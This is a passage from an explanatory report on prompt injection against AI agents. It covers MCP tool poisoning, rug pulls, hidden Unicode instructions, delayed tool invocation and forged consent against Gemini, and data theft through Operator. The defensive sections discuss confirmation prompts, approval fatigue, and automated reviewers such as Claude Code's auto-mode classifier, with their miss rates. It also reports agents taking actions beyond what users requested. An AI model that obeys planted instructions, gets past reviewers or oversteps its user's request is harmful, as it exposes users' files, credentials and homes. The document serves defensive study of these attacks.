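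Red Hat's *Claude Code* (2026) records another flaw involving an over-broad list. The flaw, CVE-2026-54316, could let data leave Claude Code through Hugging Face, a pre-approved site for sharing AI models. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026) mentions the same CVE number in its report on research in which one malicious GitHub issue could hijack agents from all three companies, which have each released mitigations.

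### Tool poisoning through MCP

In these attacks the planted text came from something the agent read while working. It can also come from the tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, lets an assistant connect to tools that other people supply through separate programs called servers. As with ChatGPT's plugins in 2023, the supplier describes each tool in ordinary language and the model reads the description. In tool poisoning, the supplier puts instructions for the model there:

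1. The user connects the assistant to a server, perhaps for a useful tool.
2. The assistant requests a list of tools, and the server returns the name, description and input format of each.
3. The user approves the server, and the assistant's software adds the descriptions to the model's context.
4. The user makes an ordinary request, possibly one that has nothing to do with the new tool.
5. The model follows the planted instructions, for instance by reading a private file with another tool.

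The security company Invariant Labs named the attack and demonstrated it in April 2025 with a calculator tool that added two numbers but also had a third input for a "sidenote". The tool's description contained instructions for the model to read a settings file and a file of login keys, put their contents in the sidenote, and distract the user with an explanation of arithmetic. When the user asked for a sum, the code editor Cursor followed these instructions and sent the files' contents to the server. Cursor's interface showed the user that the tool existed, but not its description.

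The poisoned tool had to run in that experiment because its input carried the stolen data, but it did not need to run in a second experiment. The calculator's description contained a false rule that all email had to go to a certain address for technical reasons. When the user asked the model to send an email with a different, trusted tool, the model replaced the recipient with the attacker's address. In cross-server interference like this, one server's text changes how the model uses another server's tool, and someone who inspected the email tool would find nothing wrong with it.

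A server can also change a tool's description after the user has approved it, which security researchers call a "rug pull". The supplier offers an honest tool, waits until people rely on it, and then adds the malicious instructions. An attacker can combine this with cross-server interference, where the text affects other servers' tools, but the two need different defences. Keeping servers apart does not stop a description from changing later. Freezing the approved description does, but it does not help if the description was malicious from the start.

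### How often models follow poisoned descriptions

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured the attack with 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers. They wrote 1,348 test cases with the help of language models and checked them by hand. In each case they added a poisoned tool description to a server's genuine ones, gave the model a harmless request and recorded the tool call it wrote. They counted an attack as successful only if the model used a genuine tool to do what the attacker wanted.

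Across 20 settings (16 models, four of them tested with reasoning on and off), the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. The range was very wide:

| Model | Average success of attacks |
|---|---|
| o1-mini | 72.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-14b, reasoning off | 5.1% |

The models almost never recognised the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in under 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the planted text. In 18.9% of failures, it had tried to call the poisoned tool itself. The study did not count these cases as successes, although the tool's description had clearly influenced the model.

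The most effective attacks changed one input of a call the user had asked for, such as an email's recipient, and succeeded 46.7% of the time. Attacks that made the model call an unrelated tool succeeded 36.7% of the time when the user's request matched the poisoned tool's supposed purpose, and 26.7% when it did not. Wang and colleagues suggest that a changed input is harder to notice because the call still looks like what the user wanted.

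They also conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable, because the attack exploits their skill at following instructions. The evidence on reasoning is strong, since switching it on raised the attack's success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points for all four Qwen3 models. The evidence on size is weaker. With reasoning on, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 was less vulnerable than the 8-billion one, and the largest was less vulnerable than the 32-billion one.

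These figures are for models alone, with no approval screen or other protection between the model and the tool. A product that stopped suspicious calls would do better. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the 36.5% may not match the rate for the assistants people use now.

Attacks written for other kinds of prompt injection rarely work in tool descriptions. Wang and colleagues took attacks from InjecAgent, an older test that plants text in tools' outputs, and put them in tool descriptions. On Qwen3-8b, these attacks succeeded at most 0.1% of the time, compared with up to 41.8% for attacks written for descriptions. This is probably because a tool's output is the newest text in the context, while a description is one of many and has to specify when its instruction applies. Low attack success rates on older tests are therefore poor evidence that a model resists tool poisoning.

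### What the approval screen leaves out

A user who reads a tool's description before approving it may still not see everything the model will read. Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, built a working MCP client and a malicious server to test eight ways of planting text. Some used the tool's description, and others used the notes on its inputs, a dangerous default value, an error message, or a name copied from a trusted tool.

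All eight delivered the text to the model's context. A simple keyword filter missed four. Only one also hid text from the approval screen. Its description was written partly in the Unicode tag characters that Rehberger had used to hide data in Copilot's links, so the user would see a short, harmless sentence while the model received that sentence and a hidden instruction. MCP did not require fresh approval in any of the eight cases, even when the server changed a description the user had already approved. The protocol lets a server announce that its tools have changed, but only so that the client can refresh its list.

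The results were the same with three Python libraries for building MCP servers, which suggests that the gap comes from the protocol. However, Rashidi tested simplified stand-ins for the approval screen and the filter, not commercial products. A client that displayed or removed hidden characters would close the gap.

Rashidi also did not test whether models obey the hidden text. Rehberger's experiments suggest that whether they do depends heavily on the model. With GitHub Copilot, hidden instructions worked several times but were unreliable, and models often refused them. Google's Gemini models follow them "quite reliably", according to Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*. Rehberger first reported this to Google in February 2024, and in December 2025 he found the newly released Gemini 3 even better than its predecessor at reading such text. By then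 OpenAI, unlike Google, was filtering out the invisible characters before they reached its models.

### Remedies

A first step is to show users the full description. Rashidi proposes that the approval screen show exactly what the model receives, with any invisible characters marked, or that the client reject such characters. This would have exposed the calculator's instructions to anyone who read the description. It helps less if a user connects ten servers and approves them all without reading.

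A client can guard against rug pulls by storing a fingerprint of each approved description and asking for approval again if the description changes. Package managers, which install software libraries, already do this with code. The fingerprint covers only the description, though, so a server can leave that unchanged and still plant text in the results it returns.

Separating servers limits what a malicious one can affect. Rashidi suggests identifying each tool by its server as well as its name, so that an outsider's `read_file` can't replace the assistant's own. This wouldn't have stopped the email experiment, which needed no copied name and worked because the model read both descriptions in one context. Preventing that attack would mean keeping untrusted servers out of conversations that use sensitive tools, but users connect several servers because they want to combine them. Users also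 need controls over which tools may run without approval, and Embrace The Red's *Windsurf MCP Integration* found in 2025 that the coding agent Windsurf lacked such controls.

For tools that run code, the main remedy is a sandbox, an enclosed environment with its own files and limited access to the rest of the machine. The agent may still run hostile code, but the sandbox restricts what that code can reach. The OpenHands project tells people who run its software locally to use one. Rehberger agrees, but warns that an attacker can still steal any code, data or passwords inside the sandbox, so he also advises blocking outbound connections except to trusted sites. Willison recommends giving coding agents only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits, to keep losses small if the credentials are stolen.

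Sandboxes can also have vulnerabilities. CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google's Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox* (2026) reported that prompt injection could bypass Antigravity's highest security setting, which ran commands in a sandbox and limited network access. The agent must also be unable to change the settings that confine it. AWS added a confirmation step to Kiro for such changes in August 2025, but Intezer (2026) again achieved code execution in Kiro through a malicious MCP configuration. Intezer argued that the platform itself has to protect high-risk actions.

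## Blocking, user confirmation and automated review before a tool runs

After the model writes a tool call and before the software runs it, a platform can block the call, ask the user to confirm it, or have a second AI model review it. Google was already blocking some calls in November 2023, when Rehberger tested its assistant Bard, later renamed Gemini.

### Gemini's same-turn rule and delayed tool invocation

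Bard's tools, then called extensions, included searches for flights, hotels and YouTube videos, and a Workspace extension that could read the user's email and documents. Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini* reports that planted text could trigger the flight, hotel and video searches all at once, but not the Workspace extension. Rehberger concluded that after reading untrusted content, Gemini would not call its sensitive tools before the user's next message. He knew of no other vendor with such a rule.

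The rule lapsed at the end of the turn, but the planted text stayed in the context. Rehberger used delayed tool invocation to exploit this:

1. The attacker sends the victim an email with instructions for handling the victim's next request.
2. The victim asks Gemini to summarise the email.
3. Gemini repeats the instructions in its answer and makes no forbidden call.
4. The victim asks for something else.
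5. Gemini calls the Workspace extension, finds a document the attacker described and prints its contents.

The document in the demonstration was about cats, and its text stayed in the user's own chat because Google had already stopped Gemini from leaking data through images. But the tool call still ran, because the software treated a new message from the user as a sign that the user wanted the call.

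Rehberger used the technique again after Google gave Gemini a memory. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes a document about Albert Einstein that made Gemini end its summary by offering to tell the user more. If the user answered "yes", "sure" or even "no", Gemini saved false memories, including that the user was 102 years old and thought the Earth was flat. Google rated both the likelihood and impact of the risk as low, and Gemini showed a notice when it saved a memory.

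Rehberger recommended that once untrusted data is in the context, an assistant should ask the user to confirm every sensitive tool call, however many turns have passed. This would cover injected instructions that take effect in a later turn, but an assistant that handles email has untrusted text in its context much of the time, so it would have to ask very often.

### Calendar invitations that wait for "thanks"

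Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, used delayed tool invocation against Gemini. They put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation, which an attacker can send with only the victim's email address. Gemini read the title when the victim asked about upcoming events. When the victim then said "thanks", Gemini opened the windows or turned on the boiler in the victim's home, or joined a Zoom meeting that streamed video of the victim.

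Gemini had a safeguard against one tool triggering another. A coordinating model planned each task and passed parts of it to separate agents for the calendar, home devices and so on. These agents could not start one another or see one another's context. However, each agent returned its output to the coordinator, so the calendar agent passed along the invitation's title, and the coordinator was allowed to call the home agent.

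The paper covers 14 scenarios, including Rehberger's false-memory attack, which its authors did not repeat. They rated ten of the scenarios high risk or worse on a scale they adapted from car security.

They reported their findings to Google in February 2025. In a response printed in the paper, Google said it had since added confirmations for risky operations involving Workspace data, device control or more than one application. For instance, when a user asks Gemini to delete all of Saturday's events, it lists the events it found and waits for approval. Google also blocked delayed tool invocation, according to SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works.

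### A "yes" to a question the user never heard

SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes how the company got past the new restrictions. SafeBreach planted instructions in phone notifications, which Gemini's voice assistant reads aloud on request. Anyone who can send the victim a text or WhatsApp message can do this. Instructions to open the window when the user next said "yes" failed every time. But when the planted text made Gemini ask whether to open the window, and the user said "yes", the window opened. SafeBreach inferred that the software allowed the call if the user's reply made sense as consent to Gemini's last output.

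Asking plainly whether to open the window would have alerted the victim, so SafeBreach disguised the question in two ways. In one version, Gemini asked it in Chinese and then asked in English whether that was all the user needed. Someone who knew no Chinese would probably take the first question for a glitch and answer the second. The other version put the question in the text of a link, which Gemini displayed but did not read aloud, while it apologised aloud for an error and asked if the user was still there. A driver would hear only the spoken question and answer "yes".

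The forged consent also worked on tools that SafeBreach had been unable to reach with ordinary delayed invocation. Gemini saved a false name for the user in its memory and scheduled a daily task to read out recent messages.

SafeBreach reported the flaws on 17 August 2025, and on 14 November Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier, which filters out hostile text, had stopped the attacks. But software that infers consent from a conversation still has to guess what the user heard and understood, and an attacker who controls part of the conversation can cause it to guess wrong. A separate button labelled "Open the window" would leave much less to infer.

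### Who asks the question

The weakest kind of confirmation prompt appears only if the model requests it. Operator, a ChatGPT agent that used a web browser, had instructions that Rehberger extracted and Willison published. They told the model to request confirmation before the final step of any task with outside effects, such as a purchase or a deletion, but not before intermediate steps. This can catch a model's ordinary mistakes and some clumsy injections, but planted text can also tell the model not to request confirmation, as it did in the Zapier theft.

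If the application itself requires user confirmation before a tool runs, injected text cannot persuade the assistant to skip that step. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, lists user confirmation among Google's "deterministic" defences. Google sets these in a central policy engine and can update them faster than it can retrain a model. Confirmation still fails if the developers have not required it for the action, or if the user approves the action without understanding it.

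The tool's provider can also ask for confirmation on its own page and require the user to log in, as Zapier did. This check can stop a forged call even if the assistant has no confirmation step, but it protects only that provider's tool.

### What Operator's confirmations missed

Operator showed how hard it is to list every action that needs user confirmation. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator* describes three checks that Rehberger encountered in early 2025. Operator sometimes told the user to watch what it was doing, sometimes asked for confirmation in the chat, and sometimes stopped at a separate dialog, which appeared after a pause that could last 20 seconds or more.

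Operator usually asked the user for confirmation before submitting a form, but hardly ever before typing. Rehberger therefore built a web page that sent each character to his server as it was typed, so no form had to be submitted. He described the page in a GitHub issue as a useful tool for combining pieces of text. When he had Operator look at the issue, it opened the account settings of a site where the user was logged in, copied the user's private email address and typed it into his page. In another demonstration, Operator took a home address and phone number from Booking.com.

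The demonstrations stopped working about two weeks after Rehberger reported them to OpenAI. OpenAI says its later ChatGPT agent asks for confirmation before steps such as purchases, and pauses on sensitive sites if the user switches to another tab.

Asking for approval one action at a time can also fail because several harmless-looking steps can add up to something the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested a screen that showed reviewers the combined consequence of an agent's actions. Reviewers approved fewer unsafe actions with this screen than with a log containing the same evidence, but the sample was too small to establish the size of the difference.

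### Approval fatigue

People also stop reading confirmation prompts if they see too many. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, actions ran with automatic approval, which some users had switched on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

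Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. To test how well people notice danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work. Partway through, each tester saw one permission prompt that displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command.

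The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, and Anthropic's automated classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Having people check whatever the classifier allowed would have helped little, because the testers stopped only six of the 116 commands it missed.

Anthropic sells the classifier as part of its product and used these results to justify making it the default. The testers had no code or data of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than at work. The commands were also planted and obviously dangerous. An attacker would try to make an injected command look like part of the user's task, which could fool the classifier more often than these commands did.

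Human review did better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Approving each action separately blocked about six percentage points more of the unrequested actions than automated review did, a difference well within the study's margins of error. People may have kept reading the prompts because there were only 18, written in plain language.

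Yan also tested standing rules, which users set in advance for categories such as spending money or deleting things. The block rate with these rules was 20 points lower than when users were asked to approve each action. Participants had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them, and they approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. The agent in this study overstepped without an attacker involved.

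### Automated review in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with the classifier from Anthropic's study. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in it, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains what happens when the agent reads a web page and then tries to run a command:

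1. A separate detector scans the page for planted instructions and, if it finds any, adds a warning to the agent's context.
2. The agent writes a tool call.
3. Fixed rules allow calls that only read files or that edit files inside the project. Other calls, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier.
4. The classifier makes a quick yes-or-no judgement and leans towards blocking.
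5. If that judgement is to block, the classifier reasons through the case before making a final decision.
6. If it still blocks the call, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software turns to the user.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds tool results because they may contain the attacker's text, which could mislead the classifier as well as the agent. It also withholds the agent's comments, in case they contain a persuasive excuse for a bad action. If a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address, the classifier never reads the file, but it can see that the user did not ask for the passwords to be sent anywhere. But if the agent tries to cancel a job, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the job's number in a search or made it up.

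Before auto mode became the default, Anthropic measured the classifier's errors on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Blocked a harmless action | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Allowed the action | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send out data | Allowed the action | 5.7% |

The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Gemini's check on the word "yes" also mistook what the user had agreed to, but in that case an attacker had forged the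 consent, whereas Anthropic's cases involved no attacker.

Anthropic later had the safety company Apollo Research attack the classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% of Apollo's attacks, down from 12%.

OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies actions reaching outside the sandbox. OpenAI reports that this agent approves about 99% of the actions it reviews, and that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the reviewer receives the planned action and "recent context". If that context includes tool results, planted text can reach the reviewer too.

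### What zero successes in 720 attempts can prove

Anthropic also commissioned a test specifically for prompt injection. The outside company Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, did not share them with Anthropic, and ran each ten times. A successful attack would have done irreversible harm outside the test, such as data theft or fraud.

| Model and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
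| Latest Claude models, no permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with Full Access | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted almost every attack even without auto mode, so the test provides little evidence of how much the classifier adds. The Codex results are better evidence that automated review helps. Attacks succeeded less than a third as often with Auto-review as with Full Access, although the sandbox may account for some of the difference. The test did not include the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

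The success rate can be above zero even when no attempt in a test succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* for which that chance is at least 5% is roughly 3/*n*. For 720 attempts, this gives an upper bound of about 0.4%.

But ten runs of one scenario are not really independent, because a model that ignores an attack once will probably ignore it again. Counting each scenario only once gives an *n* of 72 and raises the bound to about 4%. Both bounds apply only to attacks like those in the test. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a real attacker could keep adjusting an attack against auto mode itself until it worked.

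Willison (2026) recalls in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that Anthropic's Cat Wu had said on stage, a month before the announcement, that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". Anthropic was more cautious in the announcement, acknowledging that auto mode does not eliminate risk and advising people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Later that August, Rehberger reported an attack that got hostile code past auto mode about 80% of the time. However, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) came to agree with a critic that it was not a classic prompt injection, because Claude never followed instructions from the attacker's website.
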